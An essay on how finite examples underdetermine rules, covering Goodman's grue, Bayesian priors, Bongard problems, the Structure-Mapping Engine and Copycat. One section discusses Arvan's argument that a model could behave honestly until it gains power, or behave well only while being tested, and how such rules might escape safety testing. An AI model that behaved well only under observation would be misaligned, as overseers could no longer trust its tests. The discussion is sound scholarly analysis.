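# Which generalization counts as intended when many rules fit the same examples

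## Why examples do not settle a rule, and what "intended" can mean

Generalization is the step from a finite set of examples to cases outside it. A child who has heard some past tenses produces a new one, and a program trained on labeled photographs classifies a new photograph. The examples don't determine which rule to use, because any finite set of them fits many rules that disagree about other cases. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of a rule by its instances. Cognitive scientists study it to find out what people rely on besides the examples. AI safety researchers worry that a machine can learn a rule that fits all of its training but isn't the rule its makers wanted.

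A letter puzzle is enough to show the difficulty. Someone changes the string abc into abd and asks for the same change to ijk. (Puzzles of this kind are the entire subject matter of Copycat, an analogy-making program.) At least four rules reproduce the example exactly:

| Rule | Result for abc | Result for ijk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter by its successor in the alphabet | abd | ijl |
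| Replace the last letter by d | abd | ijd |
| Replace every c by d | abd | ijk |
| Answer abd, whatever the string | abd | abd |

Most readers will have thought of ijl first. The successor rule is the *intended rule*, the one the puzzle-setter wanted to convey with the example. The other three are *unintended but correct rules*. Each fits every example given, so someone who answers ijd has made no logical mistake.

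The string ijk is a *distinguishing example*, one on which the competing rules give different answers. If the puzzle-setter had also shown ijk turning into ijl, only the successor rule in the table would still fit. Showing that xbc becomes xbd would rule out only "always answer abd" from the table. Even after ijk becomes ijl, rules outside the table still fit, such as "replace the letter that comes latest in the alphabet by its successor", which turns kji into lji, while the intended rule gives kjj. However many examples are given, someone can still propose "take the successor of the last letter, except in strings that begin with p", provided that no example so far began with p.

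The four rules also differ in whether they are stated in terms of attributes or relations. An *attribute* is a property of one object, such as being the letter d. A *relation*, such as "successor of", holds between two or more objects. A *higher-order relation* holds between relations. In abc, b follows a just as c follows b, and the sameness of those two steps is a higher-order relation. The causal relation in "the pressure difference causes the flow" is another. People who answer ijl have preferred a rule stated in a relation to one stated in an attribute, though the example did not favor either. A learner's *prior*, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favor some rules over others for reasons other than the examples. A *relational prior* favors rules stated in relations.

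### Grue, and Norton's reply

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented color word to argue that the problem affects serious induction about the world, not only silly rules. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) starts the argument from a principle that looks harmless, that instances confirm a generalization. A thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green". Now call an object *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every one of the thousand emeralds is also grue, so by the same principle they support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be blue. The same emeralds would then give us good reason to expect that the next one will be green and good reason to expect that it will be blue.

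The obvious objection to "grue" is that it is artificial, since its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that the definition of "green" also mentions a time for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where an object is *bleen* if it is blue and has been observed before now, or green and has not. That speaker would define an object as green if it is grue and has been observed before now, or bleen and has not. The two pairs of definitions are the same except that the color words are exchanged, so "grue" has a counterpart to any formal virtue of "green". According to this argument, no theory of induction can therefore favor one over the other.

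Goodman's solution, which he called entrenchment, was that we project "green" onto new cases because it has long been part of our practices of classifying and justifying. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since those practices might be a historical accident, and contrasts it with the view of philosophers from Quine to Putnam and Boyd, who give natural properties the central role.

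Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, challenges Goodman's appeal to the symmetry between green and grue. Philosophers since Hume had known that a pattern can continue in many ways; Goodman's new claim was that the symmetry prevents *every* account of induction from singling out one continuation. Suppose the symmetry extends to everything, so that each fact in science has a grue-style counterpart. Then the two descriptions contain the same sentences with the terms relabeled, and nothing anyone could express would distinguish a world of green emeralds from a world of grue ones. Norton compares this to a universe in which every length and duration doubled overnight while every mass halved. Setting gravity aside, no measurement would reveal the change, so it is sensible to conclude that these are two descriptions of one world. An account of induction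 therefore does not fail if it cannot single out one of them.

In ordinary circumstances the symmetry breaks down much sooner. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including color, but they don't generally share grue-like properties. That fact is not part of the definitions, and an account of induction may use it. But as Norton grants, we know it through further inductions in gemology and chemistry, so the problem of choosing among continuations remains.

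Norton's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it usefully shifts the problem to the learner's background knowledge. Grue defeats only those accounts of induction that rely on the examples alone and accept any predicate. A learner with background facts can use them to choose among rules. For abc and abd, the background is whatever the solver already knows about alphabets and about people who set puzzles.

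### When two rules predict the data equally well

Probability theory makes this dependence exact. For a rule H and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior probability of the rule, before the data. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the rule holds. Dividing the formula for one rule by the formula for another removes P(D):

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

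If two rules predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the data do not change the odds between them.

Take a learner who gives the successor rule a prior of 0.30 and "replace the last letter by d" a prior of 0.10, with the other 0.60 on rules that the example refutes (reversing the string, say). Seeing abc become abd eliminates the 0.60. The successor rule rises to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and its rival to 0.25. Both have gained a lot, and the odds are still 3 to 1. Another learner with those two priors exchanged sees the same example, does the same arithmetic, ends at 0.25 and 0.75, and answers ijd. Only a distinguishing example can move the odds: once ijk becomes ijl, the rival has a likelihood of zero. (Ties like this are common but not universal. If a teacher draws examples at random from the cases a rule covers, a narrower rule gives each of them a higher probability.)

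Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through the emerald example in the same way, using just two stones that can each be green or blue. Neth asks how probable it is that the second stone is green, given that the first turned out green.

| Prior | Both green | Green, then blue | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally likely | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every count of green stones equally likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
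| Every count of grue stones equally likely | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All three priors seem fair. Giving every sequence the same probability rules out learning, so after 99 green emeralds, the hundredth is still as likely to be green as not. Neth identifies this as the key idea behind the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under a uniform prior. Giving every *count* the same probability produces ordinary induction if one counts green emeralds, and the reverse if one counts grue emeralds.

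Neth argues in *Random Emeralds* that random sampling gives us a reason, beyond finding grue odd, to assign it a low prior. If we draw stones at random, and a stone's color has nothing to do with when we draw it, then every ordering of the same stones is equally probable. "All emeralds are grue" requires one particular ordering, with all the green stones first and all the blue ones after. For ten emeralds with the switch after the fifth, there are 252 orderings, so the prior for all-grue cannot exceed 1/252. For fifty emeralds with the same switch point, the ceiling drops to 1 in 2,118,760. The argument puts no ceiling on "all emeralds are green". It does not work equally well with green and grue swapped, because random sampling does not imply that whether a stone is grue has nothing to do with when we draw it. With two stones and a switch after the first, that assumption would make two greens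 exactly as likely as two blues, but we can sample at random from stones we expect to be blue.

The independence of color and time of observation is a substantive belief, and Neth does not claim to have justified it. It also prevents a learner from learning patterns in the order of observations. If stones alternate between green and blue, a prior that ignores order and assigns equal probability to every count of green stones will still put the chance of green next at about one half, however long the sequence runs. It misses the rule "each stone differs in color from the one before", which is a relation between stones. So a prior that handles grue well can miss the kind of rule that people find obvious in letter strings.

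### Built in or learned

A prior is *built in* if the designers of a program or network fixed it before any training. For example, a program whose only operations on letters are "same", "successor" and "predecessor" cannot represent the rule "replace the last letter by d", so it needs no training to avoid that rule. A *learned* prior comes from earlier data.

The distinction depends on the stage being considered. A language model is given the letter puzzle after training on an enormous quantity of text, and the preferences it learned from that training act as a prior for the puzzle. This matters for both in-context learning and fine-tuning. In *in-context learning*, the model infers a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it does change the weights.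 In both, the model has many earlier preferences and receives only a handful of examples. When several rules fit those examples equally well, the preferences determine which rule the model follows. We can therefore conclude from a model's answer of ijl that it has something like a relational prior for this puzzle, but not how it acquired that prior.

### Three senses of "intended"

A prior explains which rule a learner picks, but only people can make one of the rules the right one, and they can do so in different ways. "The intended rule" may mean the rule the designer had in mind, the rule most people would infer from the examples, or whatever the designer would endorse on seeing a new case, even one they never thought about. For abc and ijk the three agree, which is why the word "intended" usually causes no trouble.

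Bongard problems show the difference between a rule that fits the examples and the rule that was intended. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred in 1967 as a challenge for machines. Each shows six images on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two sides. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) treats them as communication problems. Bongard is trying to convey a concept through examples, so the solver must consider his intentions as well as the pictures. Logic alone can't identify the intended rule because, as the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems points out, every such puzzle automatically has "thoughtless solutions", such as "is one of these six images on the left". The same page reports that people independently and consistently converge on the same solution to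 a good problem. This claim is based on the experience of a community of enthusiasts, with no measured rate of agreement, though the page invites readers to check it.

Puzzle designers can also overlook a second rule that fits their examples. In one puzzle, each shape on the left can be tiled by smaller copies of itself, and the shapes on the right cannot. According to the OEBP guide for contributors, someone noticed that an early draft also fitted a similarly simple rule, "copies of the shape can form a parallelogram". The designers ruled it out by adding a distinguishing example on the right. The guide's general test for a puzzle is whether a clever stranger could sort further images correctly, which tests what people infer rather than what the designer meant.

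The rule a puzzle's maker intends can differ from the rule solvers find. Fairbanks made *BP570 Shape outlines that aren't triangles vs. black shapes that aren't squares* as a joke. Its intended solution is exactly what the title states, but any solver will see outlines on one side and filled shapes on the other, and stop there. In *BP568 Solution idea would not be chosen as the simplest solution*, Fairbanks classes such puzzles as having an "overridden" solution, because a simpler rule always accompanies the intended one.

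A new drawing of an outlined circle goes on the left under either rule. An outlined triangle goes on the left under the rule people infer, but on neither side under the rule the designer had in mind. If the triangle's corners are rounded until it is halfway to a circle, solvers still put it on the left without hesitation. Under the designer's rule, its place depends on whether it is still a triangle. He may never have considered that question, and only his verdict on looking at the drawing could settle it. He might even look again at the plain triangle, reflect that no solver could have known to exclude it, and let it go on the left after all. His endorsement would then contradict what he originally had in mind.

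That last sense matters most when a system meets situations unlike its examples, and it is also the least determinate. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that people may care about one way of extending their concepts to new cases because it is in some sense "ours", even if it isn't objectively correct and they have no clear idea of what it is. If so, a system cannot find the answer just by learning what the designer already has in mind, and asking will help only where the designer understands the new case well enough to judge it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that we could count on such understanding with a superintelligent AI. He argues that even if it wanted to follow our instructions, we would find it difficult to instruct it sensibly.

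### Arvan's impossibility argument

Some philosophers draw a much stronger conclusion. Marcus Arvan, of the University of Tampa, argues that Goodman's riddle and a related one from Saul Kripke make it impossible to reliably align language models.

Kripke's version concerns what a person means by a word. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, restate it with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person's past sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The person now says that 68 plus 57 is 125. The skeptic asks what fact about the past sums makes 125 the answer that matches what the person meant by "plus", and 5 a mistake. Appealing to a disposition to add does not help, since the skeptic will ask how anyone knows that it was not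 a disposition to compute quus.

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, applies the pattern to honesty. He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Every observation before that moment fits both. That date has now passed, which rules out that one function but not those with later dates. Researchers can run more tests or examine the network's internals, but their evidence will always be finite and limited to conditions they can safely arrange. No model has ever held power over humanity, so no test has covered that condition. Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best give an illusion of success, because infinitely many misaligned functions fit any body of evidence.

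The same argument applies to teaching people. A teacher who has watched a pupil add for years has a finite record, which also fits quus with a high enough threshold. The record of every honest person alive fits "tell the truth until noon on some later date". Yet people agree about sums, keep most of their promises and reach the same answers to Bongard problems. Arvan partly accepts the parallel. He says we can get adequately aligned behavior from models only the way we get it from human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits "respond to the threat of punishment until some later date". If finite evidence can never support a prediction, it can't support Arvan's remedy any more than it can support safety tests. If it sometimes can, the tests may provide useful evidence.

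The argument that we cannot rely on a model because infinitely many rival rules exist is missing a prior. Infinitely many rules can have a tiny total probability. If the first rival has a prior of half a millionth, the second a quarter of a millionth, the third an eighth of a millionth, and so on, their priors add up to one in a million. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that training gives the rivals significant weight.

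*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a related point with a network trained on four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of them are useless on every other problem. If training picked among them at random, the network would have had essentially no chance of learning to add, yet such networks do generalize beyond the training set. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for networks that fit their training data but fail elsewhere. They found many, some close to the good network that ordinary training reached. Training evidently has a strong prior that favors some of the functions that fit the examples over others.

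This prior may not be the same as ours. The essay's addition network was tested on problems of the same length as its training problems. Barman and colleagues tested models on longer numbers, where the rule for addition is the same. Accuracy was near its maximum up to the longest numbers in each model's training and collapsed beyond them. They also examined six published methods of giving models a helpful bias. Many of these extended the range, some by a good deal, but none eliminated the drop in accuracy. A schoolchild who understands carrying may well get tired or careless in a twelve-digit sum, but does not switch to another rule at the fifth digit.

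The comparison with people begins to weaken here. People interpret examples with similar brains and upbringings, so a teacher can rely on long experience with other pupils. People also keep correcting each other. Kripke's answer to his riddle was that an extension of a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. Barman and colleagues observe that this practice continues to hold a speaker to the rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

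Arvan's rule "behave well while someone is testing you" is a better example than his arbitrary date. Unlike a grue-like rule, it would give a system with goals of its own a reason to follow it, and Arvan notes that language models can already tell when they are under test. For both reasons, the rule's prior may not be small. Nobody can safely run the test that would distinguish this rule from honest good behavior, because it requires a model that holds real power over people. Evidence about what such systems tend to learn therefore has to come from lower-stakes tasks, where an experimenter can show the learner a distinguishing example and see which rule it had picked.

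## Heat flow and water flow: a preference for connected relations

A learner who hears that heat is like water has one example and no instructions about which properties of water apply to heat. The learner might infer that heat is wet, that it is transparent, or that it flows from a high level to a low one. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, remark that a learner who chose wetness might be worse off than one who had never heard the comparison. The French physicist Sadi Carnot used the flow from high to low, comparing the "fall" of heat between two temperatures to the fall of water between two heights.

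Most people make Carnot's choice without effort. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in 1983 to explain why. According to the theory, people interpret an analogy by looking for relations the two situations share, and they favor relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones.

### Three ways to match the same two situations

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, work through a now-standard example that compares two situations. In the first, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial, and water flows into the vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the second, a metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. The learner knows why the water flows but not why the heat does. The familiar situation is the *base* of the analogy and the new one is its *target*.

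| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the GREATER statement about pressure, the FLOW statement) | |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

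LIQUID and FLAT-TOP are attributes. GREATER and FLOW are relations, and CAUSE is a higher-order relation. PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions, which take an object and give a quantity.

The water could correspond to the coffee, since both are liquids with flat tops. The beaker could instead correspond to the coffee because the beaker is wider than the vial and the coffee is hotter than the ice cube, which pairs diameter with temperature. Or the beaker could correspond to the coffee because it has higher pressure than the vial, which pairs pressure with temperature. This last mapping is the intended one, meaning both the one a teacher has in mind and the one most people would infer.

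Yet nothing in the description of heat flow favors pressure over diameter. Either can be matched to the statement about temperature, and either is compatible with matching the two flows. The two mappings cover the target equally well, so only a prior can break the tie. The one relevant difference is in the base, where only the pressure difference is part of a causal statement.

The intended mapping would change if the analogy had to explain something else. Falkenhainer and colleagues imagine using it to explain how a metal ball bearing and a marble of the same mass differ in specific heat, the heat needed to warm each by a degree. The mapping would then include diameter, either instead of pressure or along with it, because a vessel's diameter affects how much it can hold.

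### Four constraints

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) set out rules that depend on the form of the descriptions, not their subject. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the current version. *One-to-one mapping* allows each item in the base at most one partner in the target, and vice versa. *Parallel connectivity* requires that if two statements correspond, their arguments (the items inside the brackets) also correspond.

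Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate these two constraints with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." If the two chases match, the two chasers must match, and so must the two being chased. Fido therefore matches the Fluffy in the second sentence, and the Fluffy in the first sentence matches Squeaky. The two Fluffys cannot also match each other, even though they are identical. In the heat example, matching the two flows matches water with heat, so water cannot also match coffee.

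*Tiered identicality* requires relations to match relations of the same name, so GREATER can match only GREATER. Functions with different names, such as pressure and temperature, can match if that supports a larger match. A looser tier lets different relations match if they share a close common category. Someone could compare "Fido raced around after Fluffy" with "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" by treating both as pursuit.

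These three constraints rule out some mappings but allow both pressure and diameter. *Systematicity* decides between the remaining mappings by favoring those that align whole systems of relations, especially systems connected by higher-order relations such as CAUSE. It is therefore a more specific prior than a general preference for relations over attributes. "Greater diameter" is as much a relation as "greater pressure", but systematicity disfavors it because it is isolated from other relations.

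### How the Structure-Mapping Engine reaches the intended match

Falkenhainer and colleagues implemented the theory in a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). Its only information about physics is the statements in the table, and it treats CAUSE like any other relation of the same form.

SME begins with local matches, pairing statements that have the same predicate whether or not the pairs are compatible, so the one GREATER statement about heat gets two matches. It then uses each pair of statements to propose pairs among their arguments. In this example, SME finds 14 local matches. It never proposes pairing the beaker with heat, because no pair of statements leads to that match.

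Next, the program removes any match whose arguments have no match of their own and records which matches exclude each other. The remaining matches form five consistent clusters, later called *kernels*, one each for pressure, diameter, flow, "liquid" and "flat top".

SME breaks the tie when it merges clusters. It first joins those that come from the same larger statement in the base. Pressure and flow both fall under CAUSE in the description of the water, so the program joins them, although the description of heat contains no CAUSE. The diameter cluster could also have joined with flow, but flow is already joined with pressure. The program then joins any other compatible clusters, here the "liquid" and "flat top" matches, which both pair water with coffee. Of the three complete mappings that result, the one based on pressure scores 5.99, the one based on diameter 3.94, and the one based on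 liquids 2.44.

For each mapping, SME also looks for statements in the base that the mapping covers only in part, and it copies the missing part into the target. Under the pressure mapping, both arguments of CAUSE have partners but CAUSE itself does not. The program therefore produces a new statement about heat:

CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

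SME draws the *candidate inference* that the temperature difference makes the heat flow. This is true, but SME has no way to check it, and Falkenhainer and colleagues call such results surmises. Forbus and colleagues mention that the same analogy between heat and water once led scientists to posit caloric, a substance that turned out not to exist. SME does much the same when a base statement mentions an object that has no partner in the target. It adds a placeholder to the target that means "something like" that object. A preference for connected relations can settle which inference to draw, but it doesn't make that inference correct.

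The 1989 program built every consistent mapping, and in the worst case the work grew factorially with the size of the descriptions. Later versions start from the best cluster, add the next best one compatible with it, and continue until nothing more fits. This shortcut can miss the best mapping, but it found the same one as the exhaustive search in 52 of 56 test analogies.

### A score worked out by hand

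Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material*, to the 2017 paper, give the rule that turns systematicity into arithmetic. A match starts with 0.0005 if it pairs two objects or two statements with the same predicate, and with 0.0002 if the predicates differ. It then receives support from its *parents*, the matches between the statements that contain it:

score of a match = starting score + 8 × (sum of its parents' scores)

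If two parents are incompatible, only the higher-scoring one counts. Now suppose the learner already knows why heat flows, so both descriptions contain a CAUSE statement.

| Match | Parents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE with CAUSE | none | 0.0005 |
| Greater pressure with greater temperature | CAUSE | 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0045 |
| Pressure with temperature | greater pressure | 0.0002 + 8 × 0.0045 = 0.0362 |
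| Greater diameter with greater temperature | none | 0.0005 |
| Diameter with temperature | greater diameter | 0.0002 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0042 |
| FLOW with FLOW | CAUSE | 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0045 |
| Water with heat | FLOW | 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0045 = 0.0365 |
| Water with coffee | "liquid" and "flat top", 0.0005 each | 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0010 = 0.0085 |

Matching pressure with temperature scores more than eight times as high as matching diameter with temperature, and the whole advantage comes from the one CAUSE match two levels up. Matching water with heat scores more than four times as high as matching water with coffee, although water shares two attributes with coffee and none with heat. If the learner does not know why heat flows, there is no CAUSE match, and the score for pressure with temperature drops to 0.0042, exactly the same as for diameter with temperature, so the choice depends on the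 merging step.

According to Forbus and colleagues, the starting values matter only in relation to each other. The multiplier of eight sets the strength of the preference. The designers set this default, and they have revised the scoring over the years. In the 1989 version, a match passed on 80% of its own support. SME does not learn the multiplier from the situations it compares, so its systematicity is a built-in prior.

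### Whether depth should count

The outcome also depends on how the descriptions are written. "Block A is red" can be an attribute, RED(block A), or an equation, COLOR(block A) = RED. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that SME treats the two differently although they are logically equivalent. Critics have objected that researchers wrote many of SME's inputs by hand, but the dependence on notation would remain even if a program wrote them. Similarly, Goodman's speakers of "green" and "grue" could describe the same emeralds and still differ over which predicates were simple.

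Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, use this point to argue against the extra weight that SME gives to higher-order relations. In predicate notation, a statement is of higher order merely because it contains other statements. FATHER(Fred, Pops) has the same order as PARENT(Fred, Pops), even though the first follows from the second and the fact that Pops is a man. Their program, SMTB, gives no bonus for nesting. It looks for the consistent mapping that maximizes the total weight of matched statements. Deep structures still tend to be chosen because they usually contain many connections. In a comparison on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from SME's own corpus, SMTB was 5 to 15 times faster and about 50% better at finding mappings in large nested descriptions.

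Weitekamp and MacLellan also give a case in which SME misses an obvious match. The equations 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9 differ only on the right-hand side. SME matches the two left-hand sides but cannot match the equals signs, because it requires every part of a matched expression to have a counterpart, and the 3 and the 2 have none in the second equation. SMTB can match the equals signs and pair 3² with 9.

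So a program can do without the bonus for depth and keep the preference for connected relations. It may still need more than a count of matched statements, because in the heat example, pressure plus flow matches exactly as many statements as diameter plus flow. Weitekamp and MacLellan say only that the diameter mapping may score lower, since it blocks the inference about the cause.

### What people do when the choice is open

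SME shows that a program with this preference can reach the answer people find natural. Finding out whether people share the preference takes experiments. For adults, Gentner and Forbus cite work that Clement and Gentner published in 1991. In one experiment, participants judged which of two matches belonged in an analogy, and they preferred the one embedded in a larger matching system to the isolated one. In two further experiments, participants made predictions about the target. They predicted facts that followed from a causal system shared with the base, rather than equally plausible facts that would have matched the base only in isolation, so knowledge of the target alone could not explain their choices.

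Experiments on metaphor also provide evidence about the order of the steps. Wolff and Gentner showed people metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers", along with reversed versions such as "Some bulldozers are salesmen". Participants who had to answer within half a second found both directions equally comprehensible, though they already rejected scrambled sentences. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the usual direction. This fits a process that first aligns two descriptions symmetrically and only later carries inferences from one to the other, as SME does.

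In the best-known experiment with children, Gentner and Toupin tested 72 of them, half aged four to six and half aged eight to ten. Each child acted out a story with toy animals, with help until they got it right, and then had to act out the same story with new animals. In one story, a cat is friends with a walrus. While the cat is away, a seagull brings a wagon and plays with the walrus. The cat comes back, loses its temper, jumps into the wagon and rolls down a hill, and the seagull saves the cat.

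Half the children heard systematic versions of the stories, in which the cat was very jealous and realized at the end that jealousy had only got it into trouble. The other children heard versions in which the cat was very strong and there was no moral. The events in between were identical, and the researchers scored only those events.

In the second performance of this story, a seal played the cat's part, a penguin played the walrus's and a dog played the seagull's. The seal looks like the walrus, the penguin like the seagull and the dog like the cat, so a child who went by appearance would give every animal the wrong part. This cast is a distinguishing example because matching by looks and matching by role lead to different performances. In an easier condition, each new animal played the part of the old animal it resembled. In a condition of intermediate difficulty, the new animals resembled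 none of the old ones.

Both age groups did best with lookalikes in the same roles and worst with the misleading cast. A systematic plot helped the older children (t(34) = 2.48, p < .01), but in separate tests of each condition, the benefit was significant only with the misleading cast. It did not significantly help the younger children (t(34) = 1.08). Better memory for the systematic stories probably doesn't explain the older children's benefit, because children in both groups performed almost perfectly in the easy condition. Some older children also corrected themselves aloud by appealing to causes, with remarks like "it's the greedy one who got stuck in the well".

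The experiment is good evidence that connected knowledge helps older children resist appearances, but weaker evidence that this ability develops between ages six and eight. A significant effect in one group and not the other does not establish a difference between the groups, and Gentner and Toupin acknowledge in a footnote that the direct test for a difference was not significant. The systematic stories also gave more information. A child who hears about "a very jealous seal" at the start of the second performance has a clue about who will get angry, while "a very strong seal" gives no comparable clue.

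Other studies that Gentner and Toupin review do suggest that people shift their focus from objects to relations as they grow older. Asked how a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds say both are round and fluffy, while adults say both hold water and later release it. One four-year-old, asked whether a person could be sweet, replied, "Not unless he was made out of chocolate."

Gentner and Toupin offer two explanations. Younger children may lack the capacity to map a whole system of relations, which would make the change a matter of maturation, or they may not know the relevant relations well enough, which would make it a matter of learning. Gentner and Toupin's data fit either explanation or a mixture of the two. Later work gives some support to learning. Gentner and Forbus cite evidence that comparing two things can help children notice a relational pattern that they had missed in each thing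 alone.

Adults do not always favor relations either. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) observe that people can favor a rich resemblance between objects when the relational structure is shallow, as when someone calls a road a silvery ribbon.

### Which past case comes to mind

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied both situations. Outside the laboratory, someone puzzled by the coffee and the ice cube has to think of the beaker unprompted. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) summarizes studies in which surface similarity affected which past cases people retrieved, even though people prefer relational similarity in an analogy. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) adds that people often fail to recall a relevant case that is demonstrably in their memory, but notes that other researchers have disputed the claim about surface similarity.

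MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a model of retrieval built around SME, reproduces the pattern by using two stages. The first stage ignores how statements connect and compares only how often each predicate occurs in the current situation and in each memory. For each memory, it multiplies the two frequencies for each predicate and adds up the products.

With raw counts in place of frequencies, the heat description has one GREATER, two TEMPERATUREs, one FLOW, one LIQUID and one FLAT-TOP. Of these, the water description has two GREATERs and one each of FLOW, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the products gives it a score of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. A memory of a cup of tea that was hotter than its saucer, with one GREATER, two TEMPERATUREs, one LIQUID and one FLAT-TOP, scores 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, even though it involves no flow or causation.

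The program passes up to three of the best memories to SME, which can then select the beaker over the tea. If three or more memories resemble the tea, however, the beaker is never passed to SME. A person could therefore strongly prefer connected relations and still generalize from a superficially similar case, because the better one never came to mind.

### Systematicity in language models

Language models take ordinary text as input, and no designer has given them a multiplier like the eight in SME, so any preference they have for connected relations is learned. Donvito and Lieto review the evidence in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026) and find it mixed but leaning against such a preference.

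The main result in favor comes from Webb and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3 seemed sensitive to deeper relational structure in story analogies, much as people were. Two later papers disputed their methods and interpretation. Musker and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus matched people on various analogy tasks, but concluded from the effects of distractors and changes in meaning that the models worked differently. Stevenson and colleagues found models about as accurate as children aged seven to twelve on problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", but the models succeeded largely by choosing answers associated with C, without using the relation between A and B. Donvito and Lieto provisionally do not credit language models with systematicity, but call the question open.

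Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Sensitivity to distractors is compatible with systematicity, since Gentner and Toupin's older children also did worse with a misleading cast and still benefited from a connected plot. A direct test would keep the surface fixed and vary only the connections, as Gentner and Toupin tried to do with their stories. The models in the review, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also old. Donvito and Lieto know of no systematic assessment of more recent systems such as GPT-5.2, so the review's conclusions may not apply to the models of late 2026.

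Stories are a harder test than four-term problems. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks on which models matched people when analogous stories also looked alike, but often scored below chance when the stories did not. Scores below chance suggest that something drew the models toward wrong answers. An obvious candidate is a story in the hardest items that resembles the original on the surface but ends differently.

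Khojasteh and colleagues had a language model split each story into events and redescribe them in general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became a workload and a struggle. A separate component then matched the events of the two stories one to one. The general descriptions consistently improved performance, and the combined system did as well as or better than language models that judged the stories unaided. Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without a symbolic system of this kind. The result does not settle it, but suggests that the models could identify an event's role in a story when asked directly, even where they had not relied on such roles to choose between stories.

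## Letter puzzles in Copycat: if abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?

Copycat is a letter-puzzle program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s. Unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, which compares descriptions that someone has already written, Copycat has to build its own from little more than the letters of each string and their order.

Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) report in *The Copycat Project* that, in many surveys, almost everyone who is told that abc becomes abd changes ijk to ijl. The same rule, replacing the last letter with its successor, fails for xyz because z has no successor.

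Many people answer xya, as if the alphabet started again after z. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989), exclude this answer by stipulating that the alphabet is not circular. They want solvers to get stuck and look for another way of seeing the strings. Many people therefore infer an answer the designers did not intend, and solvers cannot tell from the example that xya is wrong.

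| Answer | Rule applied to xyz |
|---|---|
| xya | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor, with a following z |
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| xyz | Replace every c by d (there is none) |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor |

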